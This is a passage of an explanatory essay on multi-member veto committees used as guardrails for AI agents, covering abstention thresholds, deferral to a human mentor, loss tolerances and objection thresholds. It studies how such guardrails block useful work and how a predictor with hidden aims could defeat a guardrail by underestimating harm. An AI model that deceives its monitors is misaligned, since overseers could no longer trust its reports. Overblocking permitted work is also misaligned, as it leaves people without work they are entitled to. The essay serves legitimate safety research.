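In a second test, the agent pulled levers at random for 10,000 episodes with explosions and guardrails switched off. The researchers recorded how often the committee's highest estimate was at least as high as the true risk. Proposition 4.5 guarantees this with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the committee did much better than guaranteed, but mainly on the safer levers. For levers with a 50% chance of exploding, a small committee usually underestimated the risk.

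The slot machine example probably exaggerates how much caution reduces performance, since in most work the useful actions aren't the dangerous ones. It also had no human to take over when the committee blocked everything, so it shows the effect of keeping every veto without referring blocked decisions to anyone.

### A threshold for abstaining

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work with a different kind of guardrail. It proposes training a single model, the predictor, to estimate the probability that any given statement is true. Before the system releases an answer, ordinary program code uses the predictor to estimate the probability *p* of a specified harm, both if the system releases the answer and if it abstains. The system abstains if releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 −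 *p*)), by a set threshold or more compared with abstaining.

A threshold of ln 2, or about 0.69, blocks anything that at least doubles the odds of harm. It blocks both an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million and one that raises it from 50% to 67%. This rule is stricter than a fixed limit on the probability of harm when abstaining is very safe.

The predictor's estimate is in effect an average over all the theories that fit the data, so an alarming theory raises the estimate in proportion to its weight and has no veto of its own. But when abstaining carries little risk, a theory with little weight can have nearly the power of a veto. Suppose abstaining carries a 0.1% risk of harm. One theory predicts that releasing the answer is certain to cause harm, and all the others predict that releasing it would leave the risk unchanged. With the threshold at ln 2, the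 alarming theory needs a weight of only about 0.1% to make the system abstain. If abstaining carried a 10% risk, the theory would need a weight of about 9%.

Small increases can also add up over many answers. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds by 0.05 and the increases add, the total is 5, which turns a 1% risk into a 60% risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the risk of the whole deployment, which they say can be exceeded even if every answer meets its own threshold. They suggest dividing the overall allowance among the answers as one remedy. But an allowance of 1 spread evenly over 1,000 answers leaves 0.001 for each, so the longer a system runs, the more often it would have to abstain.

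A predictor with hidden aims could defeat the guardrail by underestimating harm at the right moments. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor. It groups predictors by their training scores, then multiplies the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training by the most that training can increase the share in a group. The researchers expect both numbers to be small, because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, and because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates. In their example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 underestimates per user. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

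The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example shows how much independence matters. A predictor that misjudges one kind of message may well misjudge it for every user, just as members who think alike miss the same dangers. The researchers also say that neither of the two numbers can be calculated directly in practice.

The guardrail relies on the assumption that abstaining is the cautious choice and that nothing happens when the system abstains. According to the paper, an agent in the middle of a task needs a conservative default action or policy to fall back on instead of abstaining.

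### Asking a mentor

A human can provide that default, and may also remove objections that the agent could never remove alone. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list how to limit overcaution as their first open question. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still count harmless actions as harmful. For instance, a theory may agree with the correct one about everything the overnight software agent has done so far, but predict that installing the new testing library will destroy the project. Only installing the library could refute this theory, and the theory's veto prevents the installation. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, citing the design by Cohen and Hutter.

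Their agent scores each plan between 0 and 1 by the reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less. Its committee is made up of the most probable models of the world, up to a combined share β of its belief. The agent prefers the plan whose lowest score under any of these models is highest.

Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor. It randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, weighted by how probable it thinks each is, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this score exceeds the lowest score of its best plan by more than a random positive amount. Suppose its best plan has a lowest score of 0.5 and the mentor would score 0.8. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 15% probability. If the gap shrinks to 0.02, the probability falls to 1%. The agent also defers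 whenever every plan has a lowest score of zero, which corresponds to a committee that has blocked everything.

The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For any such event, such as the deletion of a company's backups, the agent has a model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until someone deletes the backups, every observation fits this model and the true one equally well. If β is high enough, this model stays on the committee and gives a score of zero to any plan that starts by deleting the backups. The agent therefore picks another plan or, if all plans score zero, asks the mentor.

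The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the prior weight of the true model and *c* is the weight of the doom-predicting model divided by that of the true one. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.1, keeping this probability under 5% requires β to be at least 99.9995%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can act alone for a while first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If *w* rises to 0.5 in this way, a β of 99.75% is enough.

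The theorem is attractive because the designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it in advance. For the same reason, the agent can't tell unprecedented disasters from unprecedented successes. With a high enough β, it would probably leave a new and better way of making backups to the mentor as well. The theorem doesn't rule out all new actions, because it applies to one event at a time, and an event needs a higher β when the model that predicts doom from it has less weight.

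Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring approaches zero. The agent can even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is. As a rough guide, they expect an agent with β at 99% to use a pattern that people have missed when the evidence makes it 99% certain.

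These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent's lists of possible models must include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, and the rewards the agent actually receives must always exceed some positive minimum. The lists can include every computable model of the world, but then no real computer could do the calculations, and the agent is practical only with very simple models. The theorem about unprecedented events applies from the first step, but the results on rewards and deferral hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent may take to match the mentor or stop asking.

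Leaving the true model off the list can also undermine the safety guarantee. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The weights swing back and forth forever, with each theory repeatedly coming close to certainty. A committee of such theories may have no correct member whose estimate could serve as a bound.

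### How long the human has to keep answering

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all steps is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The agent never learns these probabilities, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

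The agent can learn from an answer only if it can apply that answer elsewhere. The researchers therefore assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, losing at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Despite this assumption, their first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty.

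The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is simple enough if an opponent can force a good learner to make only a limited number of mistakes before it works out the policy. A weaker condition is enough if the opponent can only choose a distribution from which situations are drawn, and that distribution can't be too concentrated. Under either condition, the researchers give an algorithm whose chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The total number of questions can still grow without limit. If it grew as the square root of the number of steps, for instance, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million.

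*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains the idea behind a more general construction. The agent starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that works well when mistakes are harmless. It follows this algorithm in situations close to relevant ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in all others. Each answer therefore lets it act without asking in more cases. An agent that does similar jobs every night will soon rarely need to ask, but it may keep asking indefinitely if its work keeps changing.

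The negative result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's proof that deferral fades away, because deferral can fade in every individual case even if no single limit on the number of questions holds for all cases. Cohen and Hutter fix one world and one mentor from the agent's lists and let time run without limit, whereas Plaut and colleagues ask for a guarantee that covers the worst case for any given length of time. Plaut and colleagues also object to Bayesian methods in general, because these require a prior that includes the true world, or something close to it, and a practical way to update that prior.

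### What the human takes on

Until questions to the human become rare, the human does the work that the committee prevents the agent from doing. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a night, each committee member independently objects to 5% of them, and the human spends two minutes on each blocked action.

| Members | Actions referred to the human | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 minutes |
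| 10 | 80 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 50 | 185 | 6 hours 10 minutes |
| 100 | 199 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Referral keeps useful actions from being lost, but the human's workload grows as fast as the permitted set shrinks. With a hundred members on the committee, the human makes practically every decision. Referral works well for a small committee that seldom objects. A single reviewer that blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as Anthropic's did, would refer about one action a night.

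The burden gets lighter over time only if the answers remove objections. This can happen when the members are theories, because a mentor who safely installs the library refutes the theory that installing it destroys the project. But when the members are people with different interests, no demonstration will remove an objection, because the colleague who objects to reformatting the files loses as much the tenth time as the first. If the human overrules the colleague, the colleague no longer has a veto. Referral can therefore keep every veto in a committee of people only if the human also refuses to do what a member has blocked.

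Protection also depends on what the human is asked to do. In the designs by Cohen and Hutter and by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor chooses the action. Many practical systems instead ask a person to approve the agent's proposal, which is quicker but provides less protection. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken it alone. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 14% of the dangerous commands they saw. If people were equally careless with referred actions, they would allow 86% of the dangerous commands even if the committee had blocked them all. A warning that a committee member had objected would probably make people more careful, though perhaps less so after many warnings.

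## Letting each member accept a small loss

A strict committee refers many decisions to a human over losses too small to be worth anyone's time. In the overnight software job, the colleague blocks the reformatting to save a few minutes, and the security officer blocks the testing library to avoid vetting it. If each accepted losses of one point, the agent could do both tasks without asking.

The largest loss that a member accepts without objecting is its *tolerance*, written ε. An action *a* *approximately Pareto-dominates* the baseline *b* if at least one member gains and, for every member *i*,

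*u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*) − ε.

This is the additive version. The multiplicative version requires positive scores and replaces the condition with (1 + ε) × *u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*). With ε at 0.1, a member whose baseline score is 110 accepts anything down to 100, and one whose baseline score is 11 accepts anything down to 10. In both versions, ε = 0 gives ordinary Pareto dominance. Without the condition that somebody gains, the rule would permit an action that costs every member a point and helps nobody. (In the theory of the proportional veto core, a way of rationing vetoes, ε is a different quantity.)

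A tolerance changes the table of six actions as follows.

| Tolerance | Permitted actions | Useful actions blocked | Harmful actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1, 2 | Reformatting, testing library | None |
| 1 to just under 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | None | None |
| 8 to just under 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | None | Deleting the branches |
| 9 or more | All six | None | Deleting the branches, unchecked release |

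Any tolerance from one point to just under eight sorts all these actions correctly, because the invented numbers leave a wide gap between trivial and serious losses. Real losses may have no such gap, in which case finding a good tolerance requires past cases labelled as harmful or acceptable.

A tolerance also removes backup objections. At a tolerance of three points or more, the officer no longer objects to deleting the branches, and only the colleague prevents it. If the colleague left the committee, the agent could delete them, whereas under the strict rule the officer would still block it.

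### How the tolerance grows with the committee

Members with a fixed tolerance still object to some actions, so adding members still shrinks the permitted set. Suppose an action changes each member's utility by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. A member who tolerates a loss of up to *t* accepts the action with probability Φ(*t*), the share of the distribution above −*t*. All *n* members accept it with probability Φ(*t*)ⁿ, which is one half when Φ(*t*) = 2^(−1/*n*).

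For ten members to permit half of all actions, Φ(*t*) has to be 93.3%, which requires a tolerance of 1.5 standard deviations. A hundred members need a tolerance of 2.5, and a thousand need 3.2. If a committee grows from ten to a hundred members and the tolerance stays at 1.5, the permitted share falls from a half to 0.1%.

The required tolerance grows slowly because, under a normal distribution, the chance of losing more than *t* falls quickly, roughly as e^(−*t*²/2). To keep half of all actions permitted, this chance must be near 1/*n*, and solving e^(−*t*²/2) = 1/*n* gives *t* = √(2 ln *n*). The formula overestimates the tolerance, giving 3.7 for a thousand members, but the relative error shrinks as the committee grows.

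A similar quantity appears in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021), a method for training an agent from past records without making it much worse at any of several goals. With more goals, the agent is more likely to misjudge at least one badly, so its margin of error has to grow, but only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of goals.

Large committees need much more tolerance when losses are heavier-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common. The next table compares three distributions with the same standard deviation. The power law is Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the chance of a loss greater than *t* falls as 1/*t*³ for large *t*.

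| Members | Normal | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 67 |

The tolerance grows as ln *n* with exponential tails and as the cube root of *n* with this power law. Small committees need slightly less tolerance than with a normal distribution, because a few extreme changes account for much of the spread and most changes are closer to zero. Members of large committees would have to accept the losses that the vetoes exist to prevent.

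Even in the normal case, a loss of 2.5 standard deviations is not small, since a member with that tolerance objects only to the worst 0.7% of actions. Under the strict rule, permitted actions raise each member's utility by 0.8 standard deviations on average, but ten members permit only one action in 1,024. The average gain falls to 0.14 standard deviations with ten members and a tolerance of 1.5, and to 0.02 with a hundred members and a tolerance of 2.5. A large committee that permits half of all actions therefore screens out the worst ones but does little to select good ones. Small tolerances work best when most losses are trivial, as in the software example.

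### Putting losses on one scale

The members' units matter once there is a tolerance, although they don't under the strict rule, which uses only whether each score is above or below the baseline. If the security officer multiplied every score by ten, the testing library would lower the officer's score by ten points, and the officer would block it again. If the officer divided every score by ten, the unchecked release would lower the officer's score by only 0.9 points, and the agent could go ahead with it. Giving each member a separate tolerance doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide which losses count as equally small.

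Theories that estimate the probability of the same harm share a scale, since a 2% risk means the same thing in each, but members with their own utility functions do not. The philosophy article *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares ways to rescale such functions, mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each method makes some measure of spread the same for every function.

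| Method | What it makes equal |
|---|---|
| Range | The gap between the best and worst options |
| Max-mean | The gap between the best option and the average |
| Mean-min | The gap between the average and the worst option |
| Variance | The average squared distance from the mean |
| Mean difference | The average gap between two options |

The article tentatively argues for variance. It defines an "equal say" for every theory in two formal ways, and variance is the only method that follows from reasonable assumptions under both. The essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* finds no method clearly best, but says the range method has the best formal properties despite its crudeness. Listing the same option twice leaves the range unchanged but alters the mean and variance. This matters for a software agent, which can easily propose a dozen versions of one plan.

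The range method has its own weakness, because an agent could get an unpopular action approved by adding a catastrophic one to the list, which widens the range. Across the six actions and the baseline, the colleague's scores span 11 points and the officer's span 10. The colleague loses 9% of the range from reformatting, and the officer loses 10% from the library, so a tolerance of 10% permits both. If the agent stops proposing the two harmful actions, the ranges shrink to 4 and 2 points. The same losses become 25% and 50%, and the committee blocks both useful actions.

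Rescaling over all the decisions the agent is likely to face, instead of over each list separately, largely prevents this. *Statistical normalization methods* gives another reason to do so, which is that each of these methods can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A when theories are rescaled for each decision separately.

A commenter on the essay suggested making one dollar worth the same to every theory, but admitted that this could give strange results for theories that place no value on money. For a committee of colleagues, the unit might be hours of work. Whatever the unit, members can still gain by misreporting. Under the range method, a member who gives everything it dislikes the same score as its worst outcome effectively regains its full veto.

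### Losses that add up

Approximate dominance is not transitive. If each night's work lowers the colleague's score by one point, every step is within a tolerance of one, but after eight nights the colleague has lost as much as if the agent had deleted the branches. With a multiplicative tolerance of 1%, a hundred steps can leave a member with 37% of its starting score.

Letting each member accept a small loss can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of three actions gives a different member 1.5 points and takes one point from each of the other two. The committee permits all three actions, and together they leave every member half a point worse off. An outsider who benefits from these actions could repeat the round indefinitely, which the strict rule would prevent.

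Medical researchers call this kind of drift *biocreep*. A new treatment passes a non-inferiority trial if it is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If the new treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, small losses can accumulate. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. Patients who don't stick to their assigned treatment make the drift more likely, because they make the groups' results more alike. If 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

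Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, studied the margins of 174 such trials. In trials where the outcome was success or failure, the median margin allowed the new treatment a success rate ten percentage points lower than the standard's. They then simulated each trial, assuming that 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard. On average, 52% of the treatments that passed were still worse. When they assumed that half of new treatments were worse, the figure was 36%. These percentages include treatments that were only slightly worse, so they show how often a treatment that passes is worse, but not how much worse it is for patients.

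The usual remedy is to keep comparing with the same starting point. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues' *A victim of its own progress* (2026) recommends basing the margins for migraine drugs partly on the trials that first compared the existing drug with a placebo. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends testing every new drug in a network against the same high-quality treatment.

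*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes three possible starting points for an AI agent: the state of the world when the agent started, the state that would exist now if it had never acted, and the state that would result if it did nothing on the current step. The last resets at every step, so it allows drift. Comparing with the original state gives the agent a reason to undo changes that other people make, such as a teammate's new feature. Comparing with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted avoids both problems, but that state becomes harder to estimate as time passes.

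*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also recommends running the baseline from the beginning, because the step-by-step version can miss delayed harm. If a task requires an action with a delayed side effect, the step-by-step version gives the agent no incentive to undo that effect afterwards. A common way to catch delayed effects is to predict what would happen if the agent stopped after its current action. But as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out, this forecast leaves out what the agent plans to do next, such as landing safely after a jump. A committee that relied on it would block the agent from shutting down a server to upgrade it, because the forecast would show the server staying off. To allow the upgrade, the members would have to judge the whole plan.

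Satija and colleagues use the policy that produced the past records as a fixed baseline. A new policy passes if, at a chosen level of confidence, its expected result on each goal is no more than a set amount below the baseline's. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks the one with the highest weighted sum of results.

They tried this on records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One goal was survival, and the other was to avoid treatments that doctors had rarely used. An agent that pursued only survival raised the estimated survival score from the doctors' 65 to 98, but its penalty for rare treatments doubled from 14 to 28. With the limits in place, the score rose only to 66 and the penalty fell very slightly. When the agent weighted both goals equally within the limits, the survival score reached 87 and the penalty fell to 2.5. So the limits allowed much better policies,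 but the agent found them only when its objective included both goals. The scores are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies aren't ready for use on patients.

A fixed baseline can permit a large loss after a series of gains. If the agent's earlier work left the colleague ten points better off, deleting the branches would still leave the colleague two points above the start. A separate limit on the loss from each action prevents this.

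Another remedy is to give each member a lifetime budget for losses. The agent subtracts each tolerated loss from the budget, and the member regains a full veto when the budget runs out. This caps each member's total losses, but a busy agent soon uses up the budget. In the normal model with ten members and a tolerance of 1.5, a member loses an average of 0.29 standard deviations per permitted action, counting gains as zero. A budget of ten standard deviations therefore lasts about 35 actions, even though the member gains on balance. Letting gains refill the budget up to its original size would make it last longer, while still preventing the agent from using a member's past gains to justify one enormous loss.

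### Small average losses and rare disasters

An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a member lose 900 points has an expected loss of 0.9 points. A tolerance of one point would permit it, although almost nobody would call a 900-point loss small. The guarantee by Satija and colleagues doesn't prevent this either, because it limits expected results. Its confidence level covers errors in estimating those results, and even a perfectly estimated average can include a rare, large loss.

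The committee can instead limit probability and severity separately. It might allow at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing more than five points and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing more than 50, and block any action that could plausibly lose more than 500. A single limit on the probability of losing more than five points isn't enough, because it treats a loss of six points and a loss of six million alike.

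These limits need lifetime budgets too, because small risks add up over many actions, as they did with the exploding slot machine. People would also struggle to check a one-in-100,000 estimate, because they would need to observe hundreds of thousands of comparable actions to see even a few disasters.

### Approximate dominance in optimisation

Computer scientists have long used approximate dominance for a different purpose, to shorten lists of options. An engineer choosing between designs by cost, speed and safety wants to see every design that no other dominates. This set, called the Pareto curve, can be too large to compute or read. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, proved that a much shorter list is nearly as good. For every possible design, the list contains one that is at least as good on every objective,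 to within a factor of 1 + ε.

The proof divides the space of scores into boxes small enough that scores on any objective differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε within a box. The list needs only one undominated design from each box that contains any, because that design scores within this factor of every other design in the box. If scores run from one to a million and ε is 10%, each objective is divided into 145 intervals, compared with ten million for an additive tolerance of 0.1.

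The list still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (2008) gives a bound whose exponent is one less than the number of objectives. The exponent drops by one because, among boxes that differ on only one objective, the list needs a design only from the best box. In the example, the bound allows up to 145 designs for two objectives, about 21,000 for three and 3 × 10¹⁹ for ten. When the achievable scores form a convex set, a theorem in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives a bound that doesn't depend on the range of scores, but the list then comes only within a factor of 32 of each option.

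The six actions show how this purpose differs from a committee's. With an additive tolerance of one, the optimiser's list can contain only fixing the failing test, because no member would gain more than a point from any other action. The committee with the same tolerance permits four actions. A higher tolerance therefore shortens the optimiser's list and lengthens the committee's. The optimiser's guarantee also does not protect against harm. If deleting the branches gained the programmer ten points, the list would have to include it, because no other action comes within a point of that gain.

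One result from this field does help a committee search for proposals. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that a computer can produce a short list efficiently if and only if it can efficiently answer a simpler question. Given a minimum score for each objective, it must either find an option that meets all the minimums or establish that no option beats them all by a factor of 1 + ε. When the minimums are the baseline scores, the question becomes whether the agent has a proposal that no member would block. Allowing a margin can make this question much easier to answer, because some problems are intractable with exact limits on even two objectives.

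Laumanns and co-authors (2002) brought approximate dominance into programs that search for good designs by trial and error. Their method keeps at most one design per box during the search. *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* (Batista, Campelo and colleagues, 2020) explains that a suitable ε is hard to choose before the search and that the method tends to lose the most extreme designs. The method is still used, for example in *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026).

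### Other ways to relax dominance

Batista et al. also describe *α-dominance*, which lets gains on one objective offset losses on another at a limited rate. Suppose each committee member adds a quarter of the other members' gains and losses to its own score. The colleague then breaks even on the reformatting, because the programmer gains four points, and the officer ends up half a point ahead on the testing library. The committee now permits both actions and still blocks the two harmful ones.

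This rule is transitive, so the committee would also have permitted the total change from any chain of permitted steps as a single step. But the rule doesn't limit how much a member can lose, so the officer would have to accept the unchecked release if the programmer gained enough from it. Batista and colleagues' own method combines such exchange rates with the boxes of Laumanns and co-authors.

Relaxations based on counting don't need a common scale. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2007) compares several methods. One of them, *k-optimality*, favours options that remain undominated when one looks at only some of the objectives. Another, average ranking, adds up an option's rank on each objective. Simple variants of average ranking usually did best in the paper's tests with 5 to 20 objectives.

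The *favour relation* ranks one option above another if it is better on more objectives than it is worse on. Corne and Knowles give an example in which four options form a cycle, so this relation isn't transitive either. It also doesn't account for the size of a loss. In the software job, it would permit the unchecked release, because the programmer and the colleague gain and only the security officer loses.

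## Requiring several objections before an action is blocked

A committee can also ignore isolated objections without making its members less strict. Its *objection threshold* is the number of members who must object before it blocks an action. A threshold of one gives every member a full veto, and raising it to two means that no member can block an action alone.

In the overnight software job, a threshold of two has mixed results. Only the colleague objects to the reformatting and only the security officer objects to the testing library, so the committee now permits both. Deleting the branches stays blocked because the colleague and the officer both object to it. But only the officer objects to the unchecked release, so the committee now permits that too. A threshold above one gives up protection against harms that only one member can see. Like the favour relation, an objection threshold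 needs no common scale for losses, but it ignores how large they are.

### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about the voting rules people would choose before they knew what they would be voting on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the harm a person expects from other people's decisions and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm is greatest when any single member can act for the whole group. If any resident could order repairs to their own street at the town's expense, for example, the town would spend far too much on streets. This harm falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity, when everyone can stop whatever would hurt them.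 The time and effort of reaching agreement rise with the number of people who have to agree.

The difficulty of reaching agreement rises most steeply just before unanimity. When a group needs everyone's consent, each person can demand most of the benefit of a deal in return for agreeing. When it needs only 80 people out of 100, it can seek somebody else's consent instead. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives the real example of the "20 per cent protest rule" in some towns, which let a fifth of the nearby property owners together block a change in the permitted use of a plot. An owner who held out for more compensation risked getting none, because too few neighbours might join the protest.

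Buchanan and Tullock conclude that people should require near-unanimity for decisions that could seriously harm them, such as taking their property, and less agreement for routine business. Their argument gives no reason to prefer a simple majority over any other number. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) adds that several rules may be equally good by this standard, in which case the group needs another reason to choose one.

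*On the Optimal Majority Rule* presents a related model in which a committee waits for proposals instead of bargaining over them. Proposals arrive at random, and the committee adopts the first one that enough members approve. Requiring unanimity makes it wait too long, while requiring too few approvals makes it adopt poor proposals. The best approval threshold equals the probability that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. If a typical proposal gives nine members out of ten slightly more than the average and one member much less, the threshold is 90%, so a committee of ten should block a proposal when two or more members object. If benefits are spread evenly around the average, approval from half the members is enough.

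Buchanan and Tullock's argument works only for people who don't know whether they will usually be on the winning side. A colleague who expects to lose from most of the agent's work has no reason to accept a threshold of two. The argument also depends on agreement taking time and effort. According to the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, a rational person would always support unanimity if the time and effort needed to reach decisions were negligible. A committee of theories or language models that only return verdicts avoids most of this effort because it involves no bargaining. The reason to raise its threshold is instead that its members make mistakes.

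### Ten members who make mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied committees whose members all want the same thing but sometimes misjudge a project. Each of *n* members approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with a lower probability *p*₂. The committee accepts a project if at least *k* members approve it, which happens with probability

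Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where *p* is *p*₁ for a good project and *p*₂ for a bad one. An objection threshold of *t* is the same as requiring *n* − *t* + 1 approvals.

Suppose a committee has ten members who judge independently, and each objects to 5% of acceptable actions and 60% of harmful ones. The formula gives these results.

| Objections needed to block | Acceptable actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
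|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.17% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 17% |

One member deciding alone would block 5% of acceptable actions and miss 40% of harmful ones. Ten members with full vetoes miss almost no harmful actions, but they block eight times as many acceptable ones as the single member. With a threshold of three, four or five objections, the committee does better than the single member on both counts.

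Ignoring a lone objection lets few harmful actions through because such an objection is usually a mistake. Acceptable actions draw exactly one objection 32% of the time, while harmful actions do so only 0.16% of the time, because most of them draw five or more. Even if half of all proposals were harmful, 99.5% of actions with exactly one objection would be acceptable. Acceptable actions are still seven times as likely as harmful ones to draw exactly two objections, but harmful actions are four times as likely to draw exactly three.

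Raising the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the best threshold depends on how serious each error is and how many proposals are harmful. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a simple majority is best when members make both errors equally often and the projects on offer are balanced, meaning that accepting all of them would bring neither profit nor loss on average. The worse the projects are, the more approvals the committee should require.

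### Keeping pace with a growing committee

A fixed threshold only postpones the point at which the permitted actions run out. If each member wrongly objects 5% of the time, full vetoes block half of all acceptable actions once the committee has 14 members. With a threshold of two objections this happens at 34 members, and with a threshold of three at 54. Each extra required objection allows about twenty more members before half of acceptable actions are blocked, because twenty members produce one false objection on average. A hundred members with a threshold of three still permit only 12% of acceptable actions, compared with 0.6% under full vetoes.

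Under a fixed threshold, adding a member can't enlarge the permitted set, because a new member can only add objections. To avoid running out of actions, the committee must raise the threshold as it grows. Sah and Stiglitz show that when a committee gains a member, the best number of required approvals rises by less than one, so the objection threshold can rise too. If members make both errors equally often, the committee should require one more approval for every two members it adds. In the example, members miss harm much more often than they object wrongly, so one approval is weaker evidence than one objection. The best objection threshold then rises by about one for every four new members, regardless of how harmful each error is.

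If the threshold is a fixed share of the committee between 5% and 60%, both error rates in this example approach zero as the committee grows. A hundred independent members with a threshold of 30 would make each kind of error less than once in a billion cases. Sah and Stiglitz point out that an organisation could in theory avoid all errors in this way, but the cost of evaluating each project prevents it.

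Consulting members one at a time reduces the number of reviews needed. With ten members and a threshold of three, the agent can stop as soon as it has eight approvals or three objections. In the example, that takes on average about 8.4 reviews for an acceptable action and five for a harmful one. However, this is slower than having all ten members review the proposal simultaneously.

### What the binomial table leaves out

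The table assumes that members judge independently. If the ten members instead share a single verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, raising the threshold from one objection to three reduces the share of acceptable actions blocked from 23% to 3%. The share of harmful actions missed rises only from 20.0% to 20.6%, because members who share a verdict already miss many harmful actions when each has a full veto.

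Language models share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer, an error that no objection threshold can catch. This never happened on two sets of competition mathematics problems, but it happened on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions in a broad test of knowledge.

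The right threshold also depends on the members. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked other models' outputs and accepted them too readily. Requiring at least eight checkers to call an output valid gave a largest error of 14.8% across six models with annotated outputs, not much better than the worst single checker's 17.6%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four checkers called it invalid reduced the largest error to 2.8%. With very few members, letting any one of them block an action may work well enough. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested committees of one to six models that had to approve database queries unanimously. Some single reviewers passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Committees of two or three strong reviewers blocked many of the incorrect queries and still passed most of the correct ones.

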